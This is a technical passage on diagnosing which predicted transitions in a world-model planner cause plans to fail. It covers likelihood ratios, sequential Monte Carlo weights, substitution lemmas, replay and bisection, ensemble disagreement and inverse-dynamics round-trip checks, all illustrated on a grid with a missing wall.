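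The ratios would still be 1, 100 and 1 if the wall were a sliding door that really is open once in a hundred attempts, in which case the model would be exactly right. They would also be the same if the door were open half the time and the model underestimated the chance of getting through, because the formula doesn't include the true probability. A high ratio therefore shows that the plan depends on a transition that is unlikely under the model. That is a good reason to check the step, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong. The fix is to correct the model if the wall is solid, but to choose a different plan if it is a door that is open once in a hundred attempts.

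The ratio also depends on what counts as success. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between requiring an event at every step, at one particular step, or at least once before the episode ends. Suppose the agent has a 0.01 chance of passing through the wall, must reach the goal at least once within eight steps, and chooses its later actions sensibly. If the second move hits the wall, the agent can still go around it and reach the goal in six more steps. Success is certain either way, so the impossible transition through the wall has a ratio of 1. With a limit of seven steps, the agent no longer has time to go around after a failed second move and can only keep trying the wall, for up to five attempts in all. Its chance of success is then about 0.049, so passing through on the first attempt has a ratio of about 20.

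### Weights in sequential Monte Carlo planners

Computing β exactly means working backward from the end through every state, which is practical only in small models. *Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) planners approximate the posterior by sampling. They keep a population of *particles*, each of which is a partly built trajectory with a weight. Lioutas, Lavington and colleagues (2022), in *Critic Sequential Monte Carlo*, give the basic loop:

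1. Sample an action for each particle and generate its next state.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by exp(r), where r is the reward.
3. Draw a new population in proportion to the weights, so that heavy particles multiply and light ones disappear.

With sparse rewards, these weights change too late to locate the decisive step. In an example from Lioutas and colleagues, a car is heading for an obstacle, and no weight changes until the crash. By then, every particle may have passed the point where braking would have helped. Planners fix this by including an estimate of future success in the weights, as in *Probabilistic Planning with Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* (Piche et al., 2019).

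In *SPO* (Macfarlane, Toledo and colleagues, 2024), each step adds A/η to the log of the weight, where A is the advantage and η is a *temperature* that sets how strongly the weights favor better steps. Since the exact advantage is unknown, the planner estimates it from one step, using the undiscounted per-step gain. If V is log β, the temperature is 1 and there are no rewards before success, each step multiplies the weight by β(sₜ₊₁)/β(sₜ), which is exactly ρ for fixed actions. The planner already computes these numbers, so finding the jump only requires saving them and rescaling them by η. The rescaling is needed because a gain of 4, as at the grid's missing wall, multiplies the weight by about 55 at a temperature of 1 but only by 2.7 at a temperature of 4.

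A jump can also appear as a loss of diversity. Planners measure diversity by the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the number of particles when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single particle has all the weight. The planner in *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* (2026) resamples when this number drops below a threshold. If 1,000 particles follow the actions of plan A, with weight 0 for those that fail and no resampling, the effective sample size after each step will be about 1,000, 1,000, 10, 10 and 10. For plan B it will be about 400, 160, 64, 26 and 10. Both end at about 10, but only plan A has a sudden drop, at the third step.

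Diversity can collapse without any improbable transition, though. Each resampling step discards some trajectories, so after many steps most particles descend from one ancestor. *Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement* (2025) reports that this makes SMC planners approximate the target less well as they plan further ahead. *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) traces the problem to optimizing over whole trajectories and proposes tracking the values of the first actions instead. The weight increments recorded before resampling are better evidence of a jump than the number of surviving ancestors.

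An unusually good action can also produce a weight jump, since the one-step estimate mixes skill with luck. A simple way to separate them is to repeat the same action from the same state in the model many times. If the weight increment is high on nearly every repeat, the action is good in the model. If it is high on one repeat in a hundred, the particle was lucky. (Timing varies too. The planner that Lioutas and colleagues propose scores each action before generating the next state, so a surprising state affects the weights one step late, as in RUDDER.)

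### Optimism, and holding the dynamics fixed

Levine explains why conditioning on success can also lead to bad decisions. Write V for log β and Q for log β(s, a). The calculation that works backward from the end is then

Q(s, a) = r + log E[exp V(s′)],

where ordinary planning would use r + E[V(s′)]. The exponential lets one excellent outcome dominate many terrible ones. Suppose a risky action leads to a state with V = 0 with probability 0.01 and to one with V = −10 otherwise, while a safe action always leads to V = −6. Rewards for the actions themselves are 0. On average the risky action is worth −9.9, so the safe one is better. The formula above gives the risky action about −4.6 and prefers it. Among "successful" runs of the risky action, the lucky outcome has a probability of more than 99%.

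Levine interprets the inference as giving the agent some control over the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, call the result "optimistic inference". When success is all-or-nothing, conditioning on it mostly distorts the predicted states. Q is then the log of the chance of success, so choosing the action with the highest Q is reasonable. With graded rewards, conditioning distorts the choice of action too.

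*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) shows the distortion in a slippery grid, where a move goes in the intended direction only half the time. The agent starts near a goal worth 5 and a swamp worth −5. It should first step away from the swamp, because the shortest path to the goal risks a slip into it. When each particle in an SMC planner had its own random slips, the agent frequently took the short path. Tolpin then made any two particles that took the same action on their nth visit to the same state move to the same next state. With this change, the weights reflected differences in the particles' choices instead of their random slips, and the agent mostly stepped away.

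Levine's remedy is to let success influence the actions but not the dynamics. It looks for the distribution over trajectories that is closest to the posterior, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those that satisfy

q(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a).

Statisticians call this *structured variational inference*, which means approximating a complicated distribution with the closest member of a restricted family. Here only the policy π is free to change, and the best policy maximizes

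Σ E[rₜ − log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

the expected reward plus a bonus for keeping the actions varied. The ordinary average returns to the backward calculation, so the risky action is worth −9.9 again and the safe one wins.

How much this matters depends on how random the environment is. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of inference on 5,000 small synthetic problems. An approximate method designed for planning beat all the standard kinds, even exact versions of them, when transitions were highly random, but two of the exact standard methods beat it when transitions were nearly deterministic.

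Holding the dynamics fixed makes diagnosis harder, because every transition then has a ratio of 1 and the planner's final distribution no longer shows which steps needed luck. Finding those steps requires computing the unrestricted posterior as well. The same applies to some SMC planners. In *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the model generates the next states, and the weights correct only for the choice of action, so a lucky transition doesn't raise the weight at that step. The exact advantage in *SPO* also depends only on the state and action, but its one-step estimate uses the next state the particle reached, so luck still affects the estimate.

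### Errors that survive the remedy

Levine's constraint holds the dynamics fixed, which stops a planner from relying on outcomes to which its model gives a low probability. In a planner with a learned model, however, p in the constraint is the model's probability and may be wrong, so the constraint can't help when the model gives a high probability to an impossible outcome. If the model gave the passage through the wall in the grid a probability of 0.01, the plan "right, right, up" would have an expected return of 0.01 × 7 + 0.99 × (−3) = −2.9, far below the 3 from the long way around, and the planner would take the long way. In the original model the probability is 1, and the constraint preserves it, so the plan still has a predicted return of 7 and the planner still prefers it.

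The theory mostly doesn't address this problem. The main theorem of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues assumes known dynamics, and Tolpin assumes a fixed model. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) notes that control as inference does not account for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data.

Macfarlane and colleagues do show where a correction would go. Their full weight update multiplies each weight by

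(true transition probability) / (model's transition probability),

and they drop this factor by assuming that the model is accurate. For the missing wall it is 0/1 = 0, which would eliminate the particle at the faulty step. For the sliding door that opens once in a hundred attempts it is 0.01/0.01 = 1, and the particle would survive. The factor therefore separates a wrong probability from a rare event, which ρ cannot do, but its numerator has to come from a reference.

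## Replacing predicted transitions with a reference, one at a time

With a reference, we can measure how much a predicted transition added to a plan's return by running the plan's actions once with the world model's predicted transition and once with the reference's outcome, then subtracting the second return from the first. Doing this for each transition in turn divides the whole gap between predicted and real return among the steps.

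### The telescoping lemma

Take a plan of n actions. Let Rⱼ be its score when the real environment produces the first j transitions and the world model produces the rest. The score is the discounted sum of rewards plus the discounted value of the final state. R₀ is then the predicted score, Rₙ is the real one, and

R₀ − Rₙ = (R₀ − R₁) + (R₁ − R₂) + … + (Rₙ₋₁ − Rₙ).

The runs behind Rⱼ and Rⱼ₊₁ share the same real transitions up to a state sⱼ. From there, one run goes to the next state that the model predicts, ŝ′, and the other goes to the real next state, s′. The model produces everything after that in both runs. If its rewards are right, the two scores differ by

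Rⱼ − Rⱼ₊₁ = γʲ⁺¹ [V̂(ŝ′) − V̂(s′)],

where V̂ is the score that the model predicts for the remaining actions. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove this for policies in random environments, where each term is an average, and call it the telescoping lemma.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, prove it in the opposite order. Let Mⱼ be the score when the model produces the first j transitions and the real environment produces the rest. Now M₀ is the real score, Mₙ is the predicted one, and

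Mⱼ₊₁ − Mⱼ = γʲ⁺¹ [V(ŝⱼ₊₁) − V(s′)].

Here ŝⱼ₊₁ is the next state in the plan, s′ is the state that would really follow from the plan's state ŝⱼ, and V is the real score of the remaining actions. We can call Luo and colleagues' order *real-first* substitution and Yu and colleagues' order *model-first* substitution.

Both orders divide the same total, but they test different transitions. Model-first substitution starts each test from a state in the plan, so every term belongs to one of the plan's transitions. Real-first substitution follows the real trajectory, and once that trajectory has left the plan, the remaining terms measure how well the model predicts a trajectory the planner never proposed.

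A model that also predicts rewards can get those wrong too. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a version of the lemma, under the name *simulation lemma*, that separates the two kinds of error at each step. In the model-first order, the gap between predicted and real score becomes

Σ γᵗ { [r̂ₜ − rₜ] + γ [V(ŝₜ₊₁) − V(s′ₜ)] },

where r̂ₜ is the predicted reward, and rₜ is what the real environment would give for the same action in the same predicted state. The words "same state" matter. As *On Training in Imagination* (2026) spells out, the rewards of a real and an imagined trajectory can differ at a step because the reward model is wrong or because the agent is in a different state. In the grid, the third step has a predicted reward of 9 and a real one of −1, yet the reward model has made no mistake, since moving up from (2,0) really does reach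 the goal. Comparing the two lists of rewards side by side would therefore blame a sound transition.

These lemmas are mostly about policies that react to the current state, whereas a plan is a fixed list of actions. *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization* (Schneider, Manten and Kilbertus, 2026) proves a model-first version for fixed plans, in this case drug dosing schedules in continuous time. An analyst can divide the schedule into intervals of any length, and the difference for an interval is the sum of the differences for its parts. The analyst can therefore start with a few long intervals and subdivide only those with large differences. However, two errors with opposite signs in the same interval may cancel and go unnoticed.

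### The grid under substitution

The plan "right, right, up" stops after three actions, so a fair comparison has to include the value of the place where each run ends. In the real grid, the agent ends at (1,1). That is five moves from the goal, so its optimal real value is 10 − 5 = 5. The goal has a value of 0 because the episode is over. Real-first substitution gives these scores:

| Real transitions | States visited | Sum of rewards | Value of final state | Score |
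|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), goal | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| first 1 | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), goal | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| first 2 | (0,0), (1,0), (1,0), (1,1) | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| all 3 | (0,0), (1,0), (1,0), (1,1) | −3 | 5 | 2 |

The score falls only when the real transition replaces the predicted one at step 2, so the whole loss of 5 comes from the move through the wall. Model-first substitution gives scores of 2, 2, 7 and 7, which also jump by 5 at step 2. If the score left out the value of the final state, the loss would be 10, the prediction error from the first description of the grid. That is too high, because the agent can still reach the goal from (1,1).

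The per-step gain of this transition was 4, the sum of a skill of −1, for the move wasted on the wall, and a luck of 5. Substitution measures only the luck, because it compares the plan with the 2 that the same three actions really earn, rather than the 3 that the best real behavior earns.

Substitution also works better than gains when the value function is bad. Suppose the only values available are the model's own. The model has a three-move route from (1,1) to the goal, back through the missing wall, so it values that state at 7. The four scores become 7, 7, 4 and 4. The loss of 3 is too small, but it is still at step 2, whereas the gains computed with the model's values were 0 everywhere. This is because substitution uses a real outcome that the model did not predict, while a gain uses only predicted states.

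### Checking every predicted transition

With a simulator that can start from any state, the simplest procedure tests each transition on its own:

1. Set the simulator to the predicted state ŝₜ.
2. Apply the planned action aₜ and record the next state and the reward.
3. Compare them with the prediction.
4. If they differ, run the remaining actions in the simulator from both next states. The difference between the two scores is what the false prediction was worth.

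A plan of n transitions needs n one-step queries, plus the longer runs in step 4 for the transitions that fail. The queries are independent, so they can run in parallel. One fault can't hide another because every test starts from the state that the plan assumes. If the environment is random, a single query isn't enough. For example, it takes about 300 failed attempts to conclude with 95% confidence that an obstacle is a solid wall rather than a sliding door that opens once in a hundred attempts.

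An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests how informative such one-step errors can be. They trained policies inside a learned model, with and without a penalty on the reward wherever the model's prediction differed from the simulator's. In one task, a simulated runner had to jump, but the training data had been collected for a different task. Policies averaged a return of −981 without the penalty, with enormous variation between runs, and 3,819 with it. On an easier task, the averages were 6,409 and 6,984. The penalty depended on the size of an error, not its effect on the return, so the experiment doesn't show which errors the unpenalized policies had exploited. For two other tasks, Yu and colleagues could not obtain the true errors from the simulator and the recorded data, so this check isn't always possible, even in a simulated environment.

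Measuring a fault's effect on the return requires the value function V, but Yu and colleagues point out that V is unknown in practice. They replace the difference in value with an upper bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, one such bound is D/(1 − γ), where D is the total variation distance between the predicted and real next states. This bound is useful for making a policy cautious but not for ranking faults. In a deterministic environment, every wrong next state has D = 1, so with γ = 0.99 the bound is 100 whether the fault decides the outcome or makes no difference.

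World models that predict in a learned internal space are harder to check against a simulator, because the simulator needs positions and speeds, and their predicted states are lists of numbers with no direct physical meaning. A decoder can turn the numbers into an image, but after a fault they may not correspond to any real state that the simulator could be set to. Real-first substitution still works, because it needs only real observations. The analyst encodes each observation, lets the model predict one step from it, and compares the prediction with the encoding of the next observation. The distance between two encodings depends on how the model arranges its internal space, but Luo and colleagues show that the difference in value stays the same under any one-to-one relabeling of the states.

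### Replaying prefixes and bisecting

A physical robot can't jump to a state in the middle of a plan, but it can start again from the beginning. *Prefix replay* executes the first k actions and compares the state reached with the predicted state ŝₖ. If the two match after k actions and differ after k + 1, the predicted transition at step k + 1 is faulty. In the grid, the real and predicted states are both (1,0) after one action. After two, the real state is still (1,0) but the predicted state is (2,0), so the predicted transition at step 2 is faulty.

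*EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that prefix replay could expose. Some models generate both a robot's actions and a video of the robot at work, and the video can show the task succeeding even though the actions fail when a robot executes them. Suppose the video shows a cup on a tray at step 120, but the tray is empty after a robot executes the first 120 actions. The fault is then at step 120 or earlier, and replaying shorter prefixes would narrow down where.

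If the final states differ, bisection finds a faulty transition with few comparisons:

1. Start with the interval from 0, where the states match, to n, where they differ.
2. Replay the plan up to the middle of the interval.
3. If the states match there, keep the second half. If they differ, keep the first half.
4. Repeat until the interval contains a single transition.

Bisection takes about 6 checks for a plan of 50 steps, because 2⁶ = 64 is the first power of two above 50. It isn't worth the trouble if sensors record every state, because one full run then supplies all 50 comparisons. It saves effort when each comparison takes a lot of work, for instance because a person has to judge whether two images show the same scene, or because taking a measurement ends the run.

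Bisection always ends on a matching state followed by a mismatched one. In a deterministic system with a correct starting state, the transition between them is faulty, but it need not be the only faulty transition or the one that raised the predicted return. The search can also fail to start if the real and predicted trajectories separate and meet again before the end, because the final states then match even though the model may have predicted the wrong rewards on the way. Bisecting on the scores R₀ to Rₙ has a similar weakness. If one fault adds 4 to the predicted return and another removes 4, the two ends of the search have the same score, whereas checking every transition would find both faults.

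An error in the starting state can also make a replay misleading. *R2S-Eval* (2026) replays recorded robot actions in a simulator and reports that a slight error in an object's initial pose can change the timing of a contact, so that actions that worked on the real robot fail in the simulator. It therefore makes up to eight attempts, shifting the object by as much as a centimeter along each axis, and stops at the first success. That suits its purpose of reproducing trajectories that are known to work. Someone looking for a fault should not stop at the first success, because a plan that nearly always fails might happen to succeed from one of the shifted positions. It is safer to replay the plan from several shifted starts and look for the step at which most of the runs leave the predicted path.

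### Plans with several faults

Suppose a plan passes through two walls that are missing from the model. The real agent stops at the first wall, so executing the plan cannot reveal the second. Real-first substitution and prefix replay both have this limit. In practice, one can correct the first fault, plan again and repeat, which may take many rounds if the model has many faults. Model-first substitution finds both walls in one pass because it starts the second test from the far side of the first wall.

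Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, test steps in combination. They start from a recorded real run and replace chosen sets of its transitions with the model's predictions. The other steps keep their recorded outcomes while the altered run stays on the recorded path. Once it leaves that path, the model generates the rest. Each step's share of the gap is its Shapley value. The method requires only one real run and a model that can start from that run's states.

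Li and colleagues avoid testing every combination by treating long blocks of steps as single players. They discard the blocks with almost no effect, halve the others and repeat. In one example, a policy for the video game Pong scores 21 in the model and 15 in a version of the game where the screen sometimes goes black. The run has about 1,860 steps and 15 blackouts, but only the blackouts at steps 536 and 1,311 lower the score. Repeated halving isolates those two in 11 rounds, whereas a frame-by-frame comparison would flag all 15.

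The method is better at finding these steps than at dividing the loss between them. Suppose each of the two blackouts causes a loss of 3 points. Replacing the earlier one recovers all 6 points, because the run leaves the recorded path and the model, which has no blackouts, generates everything afterwards. Replacing only the later one recovers 3. The Shapley values are then 4.5 and 1.5, whereas real-first substitution would give 3 and 3. The algorithm can also discard a block that contains two faults with opposite effects, because the block can look harmless.

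### A second model as the reference

When there is no simulator and trying the plan is too dangerous or too slow, an independently trained model can replace the real environment. From each predicted state ŝₜ, this second model predicts the next state under the planned action, and a value function scores the difference between that state and the one the first model predicted. Predicting only one step at a time prevents the second model's errors from building up over the plan. In the grid, a second model that includes the wall would predict (1,0) at step 2, where the first predicts (2,0). With real values, the difference is again 9 − 4 = 5.

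A disagreement shows that at least one of the models is wrong, but not which one. Agreement is weak evidence too if the models learned from the same data. If no recorded episode includes the action "right" at (1,0), both models have to guess from other cells, where most moves succeed, and both may predict that the agent gets through. (An ensemble of models trained on the same data measures uncertainty, which is a different use of disagreement.)

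The second model can also wrongly flag correct transitions after the first fault. Step 3 of the plan starts from (2,0), which no real episode from S visits, so the second model has no data about it and may well predict the wrong outcome, even though the first model's prediction is correct. The earliest large disagreement in a plan is therefore more trustworthy than later ones. Models with different internal spaces also cannot exchange states directly. They need a common format, such as decoded images, and decoding adds errors.

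### Evidence from executed robot plans

Roboticists have used executed transitions to correct planners whose models they could not retrain on the spot. In *Online Adaptation of Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Inaccurate Models* (Faroni and Berenson, 2024), the robot follows its plan until it strays too far from the predicted path. It then stops, and an anomaly detector flags the executed transitions whose one-step errors are unusually large. The next plan avoids transitions whose surroundings resemble those of the flagged ones, such as an obstacle on the same side, even if they are far from where the errors occurred.

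Faroni and Berenson compared this with a planner that kept its original estimate of the model's errors, and counted a trial as a success if the robot reached the goal within ten replannings. In two simulated scenes, where a drift pushed a point robot sideways into obstacles, the success rate rose from 40% to 97% in one and from 27% to 75% in the other. With a real seven-jointed arm carrying a 3.6 kg dumbbell, it rose from 27% to 46%. Knowing which transitions failed evidently helped the planner choose its next plan. However, the detector compares each error with the others, so it would flag nothing if every transition were equally wrong.

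Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, studied world action models, which predict a robot's future observations along with its actions. They executed the predicted actions, measured the squared distance d between the predicted and real observations in the model's internal space, and converted it to a consistency score, exp(−0.1d). They tested Cosmos-Policy on kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark and LingBot-VA on two-armed tasks from RoboTwin 2.0. Successful episodes scored higher on average than failed ones, by 0.76 standard deviations for Cosmos-Policy and 0.99 for LingBot-VA after adjusting for differences between tasks.

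A simple classifier that used only this score predicted success with an AUROC of 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. Here, AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random successful episode above a random failed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures probably overstate how well the score predicts success, because Ruan and colleagues calculated them only on tasks where successful episodes had the higher average score.

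In the remaining tasks, such as turning on a faucet, failed episodes could score higher than successful ones. Ruan and colleagues trace this to *background collapse*, in which the robot stalls and the model correctly predicts that almost nothing will change. A close match with reality therefore doesn't mean that a plan is working, but it can still help locate the fault. If a stalled robot's late transitions are predicted correctly, the cause of the failure must lie earlier or in the choice of actions. The scores compare observations several actions apart, and the study averages them over whole episodes, so it doesn't test whether the lowest score in an episode marks the faulty transition.

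Ruan and colleagues also used the score to choose among eight candidate futures. On RoboCasa, executing every candidate from the same state and keeping the most consistent one raised the success rate from 66.6% to 68.0%, a difference that chance alone could produce with 1,200 trials per method. This approach was impossible on RoboTwin 2.0, which cannot save a state. Choosing the candidate closest to the average of the eight predictions requires no execution, and it raised success on RoboTwin 2.0 from 90.2% to 93.0%, and on RoboCasa to 67.3%.

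## Learned checks that score each predicted transition

A *learned check* uses fewer resources than a simulator, a real run or a second world model. It is usually a small network that takes a predicted transition and scores how suspicious it is. The network learns from recorded transitions, so it can score a new plan without executing it. *Self-Improving World Models via Asymmetric Forward-Inverse Consistency* points out that predicting a detailed next state, as the world model must, is often harder than verifying that the state is plausible and that the action could lead to it. In the grid, a check only needs to recognize that "right" from (1,0) doesn't lead to (2,0), without working out where it does lead.

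### Disagreement among one-step models

The best-known check is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions should agree where data are plentiful, but they tend to differ where data are missing, because there they depend more on each model's random starting weights.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, train K = 5 small networks alongside the world model of DreamerV3. Each network fₖ takes a state and an action and predicts an encoding of the next observation. The disagreement is the variance of the five predictions around their mean f̄:

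u(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) · Σ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖².

Suppose three of the five networks predict that "right" from (1,0) leads to (2,0), and two predict (1,0). Then u is 0.3. If all five predict (2,0), u is 0 and the check misses the fault. But u is also 0 if all five correctly predict (1,0), even though they contradict the world model, because the formula compares the networks only with each other. It therefore makes sense to also check the distance between the networks' average prediction and the world model's prediction.

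Disagreement usually rises with depth, even in useful trajectories, because predictions move away from the data. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ for every depth t, and flag a step if

uₜ > μₜ + 2σₜ.

Agents trained this way did better than agents that used one threshold for all depths. A single threshold would also locate faults poorly, since it would mostly flag the last steps of a plan. Liu and colleagues' filter is less useful for locating faults because it discards an imagined trajectory only if at least a quarter of its steps are flagged, so a 15-step trajectory with one impossible transition stays in. They chose this rule to tolerate brief rises in uncertainty during exploration. In simulated highway driving, the filter and an exploration bonus based on the same signal together raised the average reward per episode from 375 to 476. The filter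 also helped on its own, but these results don't show whether the flagged steps were wrong.

Other studies have compared disagreement with actual errors, and the results depend on which actions the plan takes. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.678 when the actions came from a policy for the task, and of 0.027 when they were random. The low correlation for random actions is a problem for planning, because an unconstrained search often tries unusual actions. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), which tested predictions of a moving block, unusual actions raised the physical error 2.6-fold by step 10 but disagreement only 1.2-fold. The step number alone ranked the errors about as well as disagreement did. A shove that was not in the models' inputs raised the error as much as 11-fold but did not change disagreement, which depends only on those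 inputs.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a more favorable result for a robot's dynamics model. Disagreement and error have a correlation of at least 0.58 even among predictions at the same depth, though differences in difficulty between episodes could explain some of that. So disagreement is a reasonable first check for a plan that stays close to recorded behavior. It is weakest when all the models make the same wrong prediction where data is missing.

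### Reading the action back

An *inverse-dynamics model* works in the opposite direction from a world model. It takes two successive states and infers the action that led from one to the other. Applied to a predicted transition, it gives the residual

dₜ = ‖g(ŝₜ, ŝₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²,

where g is the inverse-dynamics model, ŝₜ and ŝₜ₊₁ are predicted states and aₜ is the planned action. Suppose a command really moves a robot arm 10 cm, but the world model predicts 5 cm. The inverse-dynamics model then reads back a command about half as large as the planned one, and the residual is high.

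*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) adds this residual to the planner's cost at every step, because a cost based only on the final state ignores the intermediate steps. The paper reports better planning across four world models and six tasks, including moving rigid and soft objects and navigating by camera. With the residual, the planner also needed substantially less computation to match the original planner's accuracy.

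The residual is only informative if two states determine the action between them. Many world models predict one state for a whole block of actions, and two states don't determine a whole block. For example, if a block is two moves along a line, then (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) all cover a distance of 4, so the start and end points don't determine which block connects them. If all three are equally common, the best guess is their average, (2, 2). A real block (3, 1) then gets a residual of 1 + 1 = 2 although nothing is wrong with it.

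Tian and colleagues solve this by predicting the sum of each block, which is 4 in all three cases. In a navigation task with blocks of five actions, their network predicted the sums with an R² of 0.96 and the single actions with an R² of −0.04. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. Long gaps between states are a further problem. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) reports an R² of −4.55 on one manipulation task and −16.8 on another for states ten steps apart. A network this inaccurate would give high residuals for sound transitions too.

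The inverse-dynamics model should also learn from real transitions, not from the world model's predictions. A world model receives the action as an input, so its predicted state can contain a trace of the action. An inverse-dynamics model trained on those predictions can learn to recover the action from that trace, even if the predicted motion is wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, tested for this by training one inverse-dynamics model on real transitions and another on predicted ones, then evaluating both on both kinds.

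In one experiment, a world model was trained to make actions easy to read from its predictions. On PushT, a task of pushing an object into place, the error in reading actions fell from 0.17 to 0.01 for predicted transitions, but only from 0.18 to 0.17 for real ones. A network trained to read actions from the predictions did much worse on real transitions. Its residuals could be close to 0 for every step of a plan, including the faulty one. A simple precaution is to train the network on real transitions and then measure its residuals on other real transitions, which shows how high they get when nothing is wrong.

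### The round-trip study

Tian and colleagues tested their version of the check after finding that planners often discard plans that work. On Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, they ran CEM on 148 problems and executed its plan in the simulator after every iteration. On many problems, CEM replaced a working plan with one that had a lower predicted cost but failed. This is why success fell from 0.56 to 0.39 during a full search. With 60 iterations, it fell to 0.28.

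They call a plan *adversarial* if it succeeds in the model's prediction but fails in the simulator. A planner's *adversarial rate* is the share of problems it solves at some iteration but fails with its final plan. For CEM on Wall, it is 64 out of 122, or 52%. The table gives this rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, along with the final plan's success rate with and without the check. LeWM is the model from *LeWorldModel*, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM are two other released world models, and MPPI is another sampling-based planner.

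| Adversarial rate | World model and task | Planner | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 52% | DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 47% | LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 32% | JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 17% | LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 16% | LeWM, Cube | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 14% | JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 |
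| 8% | LeWM, PushT | CEM | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 7% | LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 7% | LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 6% | JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0% | DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0% | DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 1.00 | 0.92 |

(For MPPI, the rates describe the average of its sampled plans and the success figures describe a single sampled plan, so the columns don't match exactly.)

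The predictions barely indicate which plans will fail. Tian and colleagues took the problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration and tried to identify which later plans still worked. The predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. The distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other tests for unusual inputs scored 0.56 and 0.63. This is expected because the planner has optimized the predicted trajectory to look like a success whether or not the plan works.

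The actions themselves were slightly more informative on Wall, where the share of actions outside the training range had an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC was only 0.56 on Cube, because very few actions fell outside that range. Forcing all actions into the range raised CEM's success on Wall to 0.52 but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom.

The *round-trip check* compares the actions with the predicted states. For a plan of H blocks, it computes

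r = (1/H) · Σ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²,

where the ẑ are predicted states in the model's internal space and s(aₜ) is the sum of the actions in block t. If ĉ is the predicted cost, the planner now minimizes

ĉ + β · [σ(ĉ)/σ(r)] · r.

The two σ's are standard deviations over the current candidates. Their ratio puts the penalty on the same scale as the cost, as in Seo and colleagues' method, and β sets the penalty's strength.

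With the check, CEM's success rate on Wall rose from 0.39 to 0.76, and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. Penalizing disagreement in an ensemble of five predictors gave a success rate of 0.61, reading back single actions gave 0.64, and stopping CEM at its best iteration gave 0.56. The inverse network took less than five minutes to train for Wall and fifteen for Cube, and it slowed planning by at most 3.1%.

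To see why the check worked, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration on Wall. By iteration 20, 44% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs in the ordinary search, compared with 80% with the check. Model error therefore had much less influence on which candidates the planner chose.

The check does not improve every planner. Among the six combinations with adversarial rates of 8% or less, success fell in five and did not rise significantly in the sixth. On Reacher the gain was small despite an adversarial rate of 47%, probably because the effects of joint torques don't simply add up within a block. Replanning from real observations can also make the check unnecessary. Under the standard Wall protocol, which stops each search after 10 iterations, allowing a second plan gave a success rate of 0.88 without the check and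 0.89 with it. On Cube, though, the check raised success from 0.70 to 0.81 even with replanning. A longer search on Wall reduced the benefit. Success with the check fell from 0.76 after 30 iterations to 0.65 after 60, possibly because the search had started to exploit the check as well.

Because r is an average, it doesn't show which step is faulty. A plan whose five blocks have residuals of 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0 has an r of 1, and so does a plan with a residual of 1 in every block. The planner penalizes them equally, but only the first has a block that stands out. It is easy to keep the five residuals separate and rank them, but the reported results are success rates for whole plans, so they don't show how often the highest residual belongs to a faulty block. Even identifying the right block would only narrow the fault down to five actions. On Wall there may be no single faulty block, since an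 error in the training labels makes the model underestimate the effect of actions in general.

A penalty that improves a search may still be a poor detector of faulty plans. To improve the search, it only has to be higher for a bad plan than for a good plan for the same problem, by enough to correct the model's mistaken ranking of the two. Residuals could do that and still vary so much between problems that no single threshold separates sound plans from faulty ones. Tian and colleagues left the residual out of their AUROC comparison, so how well it detects a single bad plan remains open.

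### Reachable at all, or reachable under this action

An inverse-dynamics check would probably miss the wall in the grid. The predicted move from (1,0) to (2,0) looks like a "right" move anywhere else in the grid, so the network outputs "right" and the residual is 0.

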